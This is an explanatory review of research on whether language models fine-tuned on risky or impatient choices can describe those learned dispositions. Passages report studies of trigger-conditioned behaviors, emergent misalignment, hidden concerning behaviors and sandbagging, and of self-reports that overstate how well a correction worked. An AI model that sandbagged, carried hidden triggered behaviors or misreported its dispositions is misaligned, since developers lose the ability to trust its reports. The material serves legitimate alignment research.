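# How language models trained only on risky or impatient choices come to describe themselves

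## Risk, impatience and training on choices

Behavioral self-awareness is a language model's ability to accurately describe a behavior it has learned, without examples of that behavior in the prompt. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Jan Betley and colleagues made this ability a subject of study in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). According to later papers, they trained models on examples of one kind of choice, such as taking a gamble instead of a sure sum, and then asked the models about themselves. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had stated the pattern. Similar experiments deal with impatience, the habit of taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later.

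### Risk

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one way across many situations. Describing someone as disposed toward risk requires a neutral point for comparison. Economists use expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

A choice between a sure $60 and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, can reveal a taste for risk but can't distinguish risk aversion from risk neutrality. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. A risk-neutral chooser, who goes by expected value alone, takes the $60. So does a risk-averse chooser, who prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same expected value. Only a risk-seeking chooser, who prefers a gamble to a sure amount equal to or above the gamble's expected value, would turn down the $60. If the sure amount drops to $40, only a risk-averse chooser would take it, and gambling leaves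 open whether the chooser is risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, explains attitudes to risk by how much each extra dollar is worth to the chooser. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a utility function u assigns a value to every outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of p × u(x) over its outcomes x with probabilities p. A chooser is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and risk-seeking if it adds more. With u(x) = √x, a sure $60 has an expected utility of about 7.7, while a 50% chance of $100 has 5, so the sure $60 is the rational choice. With u(x) = x², the values are 3,600 and 5,000, so the gamble is.

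But people can make the same choice for different reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but cares a great deal about being sure of a minimum. The self-description "risk-averse" would fit both drinkers' choices but leave out the difference in their reasons.

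"Risky" also has a looser meaning in the training experiments than in economics. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to pick a large reward at 50% probability over a smaller guaranteed one. Whether that is risk-seeking in the strict sense depends on the amounts, since a risk-neutral chooser would also take a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $30.

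### Time

For choices over time, the corresponding measure is the discount function, which gives the weight a chooser now puts on a later benefit. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, write it as D(τ), where τ is the delay and D(0) = 1. The discount factor, D(τ+1)/D(τ), is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it is delayed by one more period. The discount rate is minus the natural logarithm of that factor.

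Suppose someone takes $100 now over $150 in a year. If value is proportional to dollars, then 100 > D(1) × 150, so the yearly discount factor D(1) is below 100/150 (about 0.67) and the discount rate is above 40% a year. In the classical model, the factor δ is the same in every period, and a reward τ years away has weight δ^τ. At 0.67 a year, a reward five years away keeps about 13% of its value. A chooser is myopic, or impatient, when they give later rewards so little weight that they usually take the smaller, earlier one.

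Language models without special training are far more patient than that. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) asked sixteen models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of between one month and five years. It repeated each question twenty times, swapping the order of the options in half the runs, and found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By this estimate, even the least patient model would wait a year for about $112, so a model that turns down $150 did not get that disposition from its ordinary training.

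Cohen and colleagues argue that choices between sooner and later payments partly reflect things other than time preference. People can save and borrow, so they need not spend money on the day it arrives. In studies of people, measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the differences in real behavior that involves trade-offs between sooner and later. Delay also tends to bring risk, since a promised payment may never come. Someone who always takes the earlier money could be impatient or cautious, and a model trained only on such choices has seen data that fit both descriptions.

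### Fine-tuning, adapters and steering vectors

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The network converts a prompt into lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. Each prompt produces new activations but leaves the weights unchanged.

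Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make that answer more probable. In choice fine-tuning, the prompt is a question with options and the answer is the chosen option, with no reason or description attached.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA* (2021): leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of added ones, now known as a LoRA adapter. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. If W is the frozen weight matrix of one layer and x the activations coming in, the adapted layer computes

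h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where A and B are the new matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. For a layer with d rows and k columns, the count of trainable numbers falls from d × k to r × (d + k). With 4,000 rows, 4,000 columns and a rank of 1, that is 8,000 numbers in place of 16 million.

At rank 1, A is a single row, so multiplying it by x gives one number, and B is a single column. Whatever the prompt, the adapter can only add B, scaled by that number, to the layer's output.

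A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers v, the same for every prompt, that the experimenter adds to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. One way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as descriptions of thrill-seekers and of cautious people, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Another is to train v directly, keeping all the model's weights frozen and adjusting v until the desired answers become probable.

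Steering is useful for studying self-reports because it bypasses the prompt. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that an experimenter can steer a model in the same way while it plays a gambling game and while it fills in a questionnaire about itself. With only prompts, the two situations always differ in wording, and that difference alone might cause a mismatch between how the model describes itself and how it behaves.

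### Out-of-context reasoning

If a model trained only on individual choices then describes the pattern in them, it has drawn a conclusion that no single example contained. This is a case of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is currently working from. Its simplest example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down 1989 has combined two facts internally.

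The inductive kind is closer to this report's subject. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on scattered observations and tested whether the models could state the underlying fact. One set of training documents gave only distances and directions between known cities and an unnamed one, which had a label such as "City 12345". After training, the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer further questions about it. Models trained only on the outcomes of single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased.

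Evans says that some of this reasoning may happen during training rather than when the model answers, as the network finds a compact way to store many examples. He also concedes that it is often impossible to be sure whether a model has reasoned or memorized.

Training on risky choices resembles the coin experiment, with each choice as a flip and "risk-seeking" as the bias. However, the coin was biased before the model saw any data, whereas the training that makes a model risk-seeking also supplies the evidence that it is. A correct answer is harder to interpret as a result.

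### The experiment

The basic design has two stages. In the first, the experimenter writes many questions that each offer a risky and a safe option, always marks the same kind of option as the answer, and fine-tunes a model on these question-answer pairs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reuses the task from Betley and colleagues, and describes a variety of invented scenarios that don't label which option is risky. The experimenter then tests the model on new scenarios held back from training, to check that it has learned the tendency and not just the particular answers.

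In the second stage, the experimenter opens a new conversation that contains no past choices and asks the model about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one exchange from the original study, in which the model answered "Risk-seeking" to the question "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" Bozoukov and colleagues list other questions. For one, the model answers with a single word, risk or safety. For another, it gives a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). For a third, the experimenter tells the model that it was fine-tuned on choices between lotteries and asks which way it now leans, so the model has very little to work out beyond the direction.

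Keeping the two stages separate matters because if the choices were still in the prompt, the model could infer the pattern from them as any outsider would. The training data also leaves out descriptions of the pattern, so the model cannot simply repeat one. It could still guess correctly, since a question about risk has only two natural answers, so it helps to train a second model on the safe options and see whether its answers move the other way.

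*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) made guessing much harder. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase to make: Macbeth always chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators. Every purchase involved five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100. The character took whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights, and later asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. A preference for low ceilings was as likely as one for high ceilings, so the models could not work out the weights from common sense. The researchers also asked the original models the same questions, to measure how well a model could do by guessing alone.

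Whichever version one uses, an answer such as "risk-seeking" raises three questions, one of which is whether it is true. Kocielnik and colleagues note that developers treat self-reports as an easier substitute for testing behavior, which works only if the same disposition produces both what a model says about itself and what it does. A model might call itself bold after training and still gamble only on questions that resemble its training examples.

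Another question is whether a model can still describe its disposition accurately when that disposition is conditional. Wang and colleagues also describe a version of the task in which the model is trained to take risks when the prompt contains a particular feature, called a trigger, and to play safe otherwise. Neither "risk-seeking" nor "cautious" is then a full answer, and the model may have to describe the condition when the trigger is absent from the prompt.

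Plunkett and colleagues leave open two explanations for where the model's self-report comes from in the original result. The model may have introspective access to its own tendency, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it describe itself as a risk-taker, without any self-examination. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the stronger view that the result requires privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. The model would answer "risk-seeking" with or without introspection, so that answer alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

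## What models say about themselves after training on choices alone

Later papers give second-hand accounts of what Betley and colleagues found, and they agree on the finding but differ in how strongly they state it. Plunkett and colleagues write that models fine-tuned to be risk-seeking or risk-averse could report those tendencies "with significant accuracy", without any hint of them in the prompt. Wang and colleagues write more cautiously that models could report the behavior "in some circumstances". Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, call the ability unreliable in models that have not been trained to report their behavior.

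These accounts are compatible, because the models' answers can lean in the right direction on average even when many individual answers are wrong. The replications are the better source for how often the answers are right, which depends on the model and the question.

### Two replications on Gemma

The original study used GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, an early account of work that Wang and colleagues later wrote up as a paper, repeats the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B. This Google model has 12 billion weights, which anyone can download, train and inspect.

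The training data consisted of 288 questions, each with a risky and a safe option. In one, the model chooses between posting a meme that is certain to get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 likes or none. The researchers randomized which option was A and which was B, so a model could not do well by always giving the same letter.

The meme question gives no probabilities, and the second meme has the higher expected value if its chance of getting 1,000 likes is above 10%, so "risky" has its looser meaning here too.

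The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the questions (about 230) to training and held back the other 20% (about 58). They trained one copy of the model on the risky answers and another on the safe ones. On the held-out questions, the copies' choices matched their training about 97% of the time, so they had learned a tendency that carried over to new scenarios.

Next, the researchers asked ten questions about the model itself, each worded so that the next word would be either a risky or a safe answer. They did not simply count answers. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate. The researchers took the logit of the risky answer and subtracted that of the safe one. If z stands for the logit and P for the probability, then

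P(risky) / P(safe) = e^(z_risky − z_safe)

A difference of 2 means the risky answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the safe one, and a difference of −2 means the reverse. This measure picks up small shifts that a count of answers would miss, so a model can move toward "risky" and still be more likely to answer "safe".

By this measure, the fine-tuned models' self-descriptions reflected what they had learned. An adapter on a single middle layer did almost as well as adapters on all layers, which was an early clue to the mechanism.

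Bozoukov and colleagues got a cleaner result from the smaller and older Gemma 2 9B. The share of its answers that correctly described the trained behavior was 1.00, both with adapters throughout the network and with one rank-1 adapter on one layer. The score is based on the three types of question described earlier, in which the model chooses between risk and safety, names the direction of the fine-tuning, or gives a risk rating from 0 to 100.

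We can't tell how much of Gemma 2 9B's perfect score came from training, because the paper doesn't give the model's score before fine-tuning or include a copy trained on safe choices. The Gemma 3 experiment has less tidy results, but it is better evidence that the training caused the answers because it includes two copies trained on opposite choices.

Bozoukov and colleagues also tested two other behaviors from the original study. Models trained to write insecure code scored 0.85 with the small adapter. Other models learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the player tries to get someone else to say a secret word without saying it first. On questions about their secret word, these models scored 0.66 when it was "ring" and 0.56 when it was "spring". One of the questions offers ten words to choose from, and another asks for a dictionary definition of the secret word, so guessing helps much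 less than it does with risk or safety. But the base model also differed for each behavior, so the difference in scores may not be due to the questions alone.

### Reporting more than a direction

The answer "risky" rather than "safe" gives only the direction of a preference. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could also report how much weight they give each feature of a purchase, after training them on the choices of invented characters with five random weights each. After fine-tuning, the weights inferred from the models' choices correlated with the characters' weights at r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The weights the models reported correlated with those inferred from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

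The original models' answers to the same questions gave correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common-sense guessing as the main explanation. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights. The reports contain some information about the models' preferences, but anyone relying on a single reported weight would often be misled.

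Smaller models often fail this harder test. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated it on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, using sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between their preference weights and the intended ones. Only the 32B model showed signs of reporting its new preferences accurately. In the 4B and 8B models, reported and actual weights were negatively correlated, so these models tended to report higher weights where their actual weights were lower.

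Accurate reporting also came late in training. In a separate run of the 32B model by Atkinson and colleagues, the model's choices at checkpoint 1,000 correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although no training example in between required a report. A researcher who stopped training as soon as the choices looked right would have concluded that the model could not describe them.

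Atkinson and colleagues also tested two sizes of Gemma 4. Again, only the larger model, with 31 billion weights, gave strong self-reports, but these did not lag far behind its choices.

Gemma models with 9 and 12 billion parameters most likely succeed on the risk task because it is easier than the purchase experiment. All 288 training questions push the model's risk preference in the same direction, and the model has to report only that direction. In the purchase experiment, it has to keep 500 weights apart and give a number for each.

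### What the wording contributes

The questions about risk also give the model a lot of help. One from Bozoukov and colleagues begins "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and requires a one-word answer without euphemisms. This names the relevant trait and limits the model to two answers. The question about fine-tuning reveals that there is a pattern and that it involves choices between lotteries.

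The risky and safe copies of Gemma 3 faced the same questions, so the wording can't explain the whole result. But because the questions offered both words, the tests show only that training determined which one the model favored, not that it would have brought up risk unprompted.

It is also unclear whether the answers are specifically about the model. The interim report describes a second version of the ten questions, reworded to be objective and to leave out the word "you". The change made little difference to the scores. A model trained to gamble may favor risky answers to any question about risk, including questions about itself. The test has only ten questions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating "I am risk-seeking" as self-knowledge.

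The Gemma 3 team also left out the chat format, the template that normally marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's turn begins. As in the original study, they gave the model only the question. In their experience, this keeps the model from replying that it is a language model and so has no personality.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chat model answered a series of questions about choosing between up to 20 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. When a user asked how it knew its answer, it replied that it had no personal preferences or inherent sense of time and had based its response on how people commonly decide.

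Leaving out the chat template is reasonable for finding out what information the model has, but it shows less about what the finished chatbot would tell a user. The same fine-tuned model might describe itself as a risk-taker when it completes plain text but deny having any preferences in a chat window.

### Open questions and introspection adapters

An open question gives the model much less information about which behavior to describe. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of models, each with a known behavior, such as adding errors when a user wanted spelling fixed. They then asked the models questions such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" Without further training, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights all described their implanted behavior less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better.

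The researchers then trained an introspection adapter, a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own behavior. They froze the weights of a fine-tuned model with a known behavior, attached the adapter, and adjusted it to make the correct description more probable. They repeated this with the same adapter on many fine-tuned models. Each model had a different correct description, so the adapter could not succeed by learning a single answer.

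When Shenoy and colleagues attached the finished adapter to models it had not been trained on, the rate of correct descriptions rose to 37.7% for the 0.6B model and 77.3% for the 14B model. They conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information the models already hold, because even a single fixed vector, added at one layer of the 14B model, raised the rate to 2.38 times the rate without help.

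Some of their training models, a group of 98, resemble those in the risk experiment. They followed simple rules, such as always buying the cheapest home, and the researchers removed explicit mentions of the rule from the training answers. Other behaviors were harder to describe because they appeared only rarely or only for certain prompts. The gap between a score of 1.00 on risk and less than 10% here therefore reflects behaviors that are harder to describe, as well as less helpful questions.

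Plunkett and colleagues found that training models to report their preferences also makes them better at reporting numerical ones. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini.

An introspection adapter works best on behaviors similar to those it was trained on. With a 14B model, adapters trained on one category of behavior correctly described 20.5% of held-out behaviors, and an adapter trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4%. On AuditBench, a separate set of 56 models with hidden concerning behaviors, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% and then stopped improving.

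The adapters also produce many false reports, and they tend to make a model claim some of the behaviors from their training even when it has none of them. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, two models that sandbagged reported some form of it in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models that did not sandbag still reported it in 15.8%. The difference is useful for comparing models, but a single report of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model does it.

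In these experiments, the researchers chose each behavior before asking about it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested models' reports of changes that their trainers may not have intended, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and used 1,523 prompts to measure whether fine-tuning had made each one more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. Adapters trained to report these changes also worked on new models and new categories of harm. The adapters' task was more guided than an open question, though, because each question was about a particular category of harm.

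### When later training reverses the behavior

If a self-description reflects a model's current disposition, it should change again when further training removes that disposition. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested this with harmfulness instead of risk, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

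The researchers relied on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, flawed data makes a model harmful in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned some models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then trained each model again on the same kind of task, this time with correct answers or secure code.

At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies. They also asked what the models would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, and whether the models were harmless or harmful. For that last question they averaged four methods, including a direct choice and a numerical rating. The most unusual one told the model to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. All results are on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three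 model sizes:

| Training data | Measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Measured harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Harmful intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models had an average measured harmfulness of 0.07. The averages on every measure fell after the corrective training, so the self-ratings rose and fell with the behavior. Across 15 model versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

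After the correction, the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness fell by 77%, but their measured harmfulness fell by only 39%. The smaller models accounted for most of this difference. Measured harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18 in the full GPT-4.1, but stayed well above its starting point in mini and nano, even though both rated themselves as much less harmful. In the nano model trained on code, it rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

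Part of the gap may come from how Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm. They generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the worst, so a model that was harmful one time in ten could still score high for harm, while the self-rating was an average. Even so, a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

The trivia models' answers also depended on how the questions were worded. The models appeared most harmful when choosing between two traits and least harmful when giving a number. Vaugrante and colleagues had first tried open questions about the models' intentions, but many answers were ambiguous or random, so they switched to fixed options.

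They also concede that the harmful training may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without any self-examination. The reversal doesn't rule this out, because the corrective training could have undone that habit along with the behavior. Wrong trivia answers also differ a lot from choices between a gamble and a sure thing, so the study is only indirect evidence that a model's description of its attitude to risk would reverse the same way.

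### Impatience

The evidence on impatience is very thin. Betley and colleagues also trained myopic models and described the experiment in an appendix. Later papers that summarize their study describe the risk result but omit this one. No later study appears to have fine-tuned a model on choices between sooner and later rewards and then asked it to describe itself.

The closest study is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on written advice rather than choices. The model recommended quick fixes with long-term downsides.

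Other recent work changes a model's patience without asking the model about it. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made a steering vector for Qwen3-32B from the difference between short-term and long-term answers. They then asked the model to choose between a sum of money now and another sum after a delay of one hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be, on average, 2.67 times the earlier one for the model to choose it. Strong steering toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12.

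A convenient way to start the missing experiment would be to apply the same vector and ask the model how patient it is. The answer might be hard to interpret because, as Mráz and Shenk caution, their vector may also carry related qualities, such as urgency or abstraction. A model steered toward the short term might call itself practical or decisive, and that could be as accurate as "impatient". Their money questions were also written as a user asking for advice, so they measured what the model recommends, not what it would want for itself.

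Asking an untrained model about its patience would not fill the gap either, because it may have no stable disposition to describe. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. The questionnaire estimates k, where a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its full value. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a reward 30 days away would keep at least 87% of its value for the models and about 72% for people.

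The models look patient on that questionnaire, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. The model chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Neither "patient" nor "impatient" would accurately describe a model that chooses like this. Fine-tuning on consistent choices would first have to give it a preference that stayed the same when the options were swapped.

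## What would make such a self-description accurate

Suppose a model that has learned to take gambles rates itself 90 out of 100 for risk-seeking. The rating is right in direction if the model does prefer gambles, in degree if the strength of that preference matches a score of 90, and in scope if the preference holds in every kind of situation the rating covers. The risk experiments have mostly tested direction, which is the easiest of the three to get right by luck.

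### Direction

When the only possible answers are "risky" and "safe", a model with no self-knowledge will still be right half the time. Asking it ten rewordings of the question helps less than ten independent tests would, because a model that favors the word "risky" for some irrelevant reason will probably favor it all ten times. Its chance of a perfect score therefore stays close to one in two, whereas ten independent guesses would all be right only about once in 1,000 attempts, since (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

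Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats related questions as a cluster. If the answers within a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction made the standard error about three times as large. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give a formula for the size of the problem, known as the design effect:

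DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing n by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.8 have a DEFF of 8.2, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent answers.

A researcher who wants ten independent tests needs ten separately trained models rather than ten questions for one model. If five of the models learn to take risks and five learn to play safe, always answering "risky" will be right for only five.

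Such a habit could be as trivial as preferring the first option. In their review of earlier work, Didenko and colleagues describe a balanced set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. In another experiment, GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. A question that offers "risk or safety" should therefore also be asked as "safety or risk".

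Consistent self-descriptions can still be inaccurate. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), each model described itself in much the same way when asked repeatedly, but different models also gave similar descriptions. A model's self-description predicted other models' behavior nearly as well as it predicted that model's own behavior.

A model that leans neither way also cannot describe itself accurately if its only choices are "risky" and "safe". In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise, or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the safe option is its certainty equivalent. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, so a risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and has no reason to gamble once it reaches 10. Its estimated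 switch is therefore about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, which makes it risk-averse, but GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, so both "risky" and "safe" would be wrong for it.

### What the choices leave open

Checking a self-description also requires knowing which disposition the model has, and the training choices may not reveal it. The meme question offers a choice between 100 sure likes and an unstated chance of 1,000, so the gamble has the higher expected value whenever that chance is above 10%. A model that assumes even odds would expect 500 likes from the gamble and would choose it even without any taste for risk.

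Even a risk-averse chooser might gamble here. With the utility function u(x) = √x, the sure 100 likes are worth 10 and the gamble is worth 31.6p, so the gamble is better when p is above about 32%. A cruder rule, "take the option with the largest possible prize", leads to the same choice without using probabilities.

Other gambles would separate these possibilities:

| Chooser | 100 for sure or a 50% chance of 1,000 | 600 for sure or a 50% chance of 1,000 | 990 for sure or a 1% chance of 1,000 |
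|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, u(x) = √x | Gamble | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| Risk-neutral, u(x) = x | Gamble | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| Risk-seeking, u(x) = x² | Gamble | Gamble | Sure amount |
| Takes the largest prize | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

All four choosers make the same choice on an even-odds question like the one about memes. If "risk-seeking" only means "tends to pick gambles over sure things", it describes all of them in that situation. In the economist's sense, it doesn't describe the risk-averse and risk-neutral choosers. The held-out questions used to test the Gemma 3 models came from the same set as the training questions, so a 97% match shows only that a model learned some rule that fits the set, not which one.

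The safe copy's choices are somewhat more informative. At even odds, neither a risk-neutral chooser nor one with square-root utility would take the 100 likes, so a model that assumed even odds and still took them must be strongly risk-averse. But the safe copy might instead have assumed that going viral is very unlikely.

Mikaelson and colleagues point out a further ambiguity, like that of the two coffee drinkers. A choice may reflect how much the chooser values each reward instead of their attitude to risk. A person might gamble on the second meme because 100 likes are worth nothing to them and only a viral post counts. This explanation becomes less plausible when a model gambles across many scenarios with different kinds of reward, because explaining each choice separately is more complicated than assuming one general tendency to take risks.

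Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing the disposition before they write the training data. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B that learned from lotteries according to a known utility function. The functions belong to a standard family in which a parameter θ sets the attitude to risk:

u(x) = x^(1−θ) / (1−θ), or ln x when θ = 1

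A θ of 0 is risk-neutral, positive values are risk-averse and negative values are risk-seeking. The versions had a θ of −5, 0.71 or 1. A researcher can compare the self-description of a model trained this way with the intended risk preference, but still has to check that the model learned that preference.

Choices over time are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose every training question offers a smaller sum now or a larger sum later, and the trained answer is always the smaller sum. The model may have become impatient, or it may have learned to prefer smaller amounts. Two further questions would distinguish these. If the choice is between $100 and $150, both paid today, an impatient model takes the $150 and a model that prefers smaller amounts takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 today and $100 in a year, the impatient model takes the money today and the other model has no preference.

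It would be odd for a person to prefer less money, but a model trained only on the original questions would get them all right with that preference. A less extreme possibility is that the chooser pays little attention to amounts. Steele, Gwinner and colleagues (2019), in *Experience Matters*, studied this in people who chose between a few mini M&Ms after a short wait and more after a longer one. They varied the ratio of the delays separately from the ratio of the amounts, so they could estimate how much each influenced the choices. Someone who takes the smaller, earlier reward may be very sensitive to delay, not very sensitive to amount, or both. "Impatient" describes that person accurately only if they are very sensitive to delay.

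Attitudes to risk also affect how impatient a choice looks. When Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, measured both in Danish adults, they estimated significantly lower discount rates than earlier studies had, because most of the participants were risk-averse. The reason is that a chooser with diminishing utility gains less from the extra money. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year satisfies

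u(100) = D(1) × u(150)

If utility is proportional to dollars, the discount rate is about 40% a year, as before. If utility is √x, D(1) is 0.82 and the rate is about 20%. The person is impatient either way, but the first rate is about twice the second.

### Degree

It is hard to check whether a rating of 90 out of 100 is too high or too low because nobody has said what a model rated 90 should do. A report in the same units as the behavior would be easier to check. If a model said that it would exchange the 20-token gamble for a sure 7.6 tokens, a researcher could compare that figure with the certainty equivalent implied by its choices. For patience, the model could state the yearly interest rate at which it would agree to wait, and the researcher could compare this with the rate that best fits its choices. This works only if the choices are consistent enough to imply a single rate, so Fish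 and colleagues calculate a reliability score alongside each rate.

Plunkett and colleagues came closest to this kind of test with their 100 characters, whose five random weights determined which of two products they would buy. The better option was the one with the higher value of

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is an attribute, rescaled so that different units become comparable. To take a simplified case with two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and +30 for floor area. A large condo with high ceilings, at 0.8 for area and 0.9 for height, gets 24 − 54 = −30. A smaller one with low ceilings, at 0.4 and 0.3, gets 12 − 18 = −6, so Macbeth buys the smaller one.

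After the training, the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each make 5,000 new purchases, and used logistic regression to work out the weights behind them. This method finds the five numbers b that best predict the choices when

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

where P(A) is the probability of choosing option A and each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute. The fitted numbers measure what the model does, which may differ from what its trainers intended.

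For the self-reports, the researchers showed the model two options and told it to give only the weights it was using, from −100 to 100, without stating its decision. They did this ten times for each character, each time in a new conversation, and averaged the answers.

For the second experiment, which added training on correct reports for half of the characters, they also swapped the two halves and averaged the results. A third experiment dealt with native preferences, meaning those the models had without any training on choices. It used 100 new characters who had not appeared in the training data, and asked, for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The table gives the correlations from all three experiments:

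| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model's reports and its own weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
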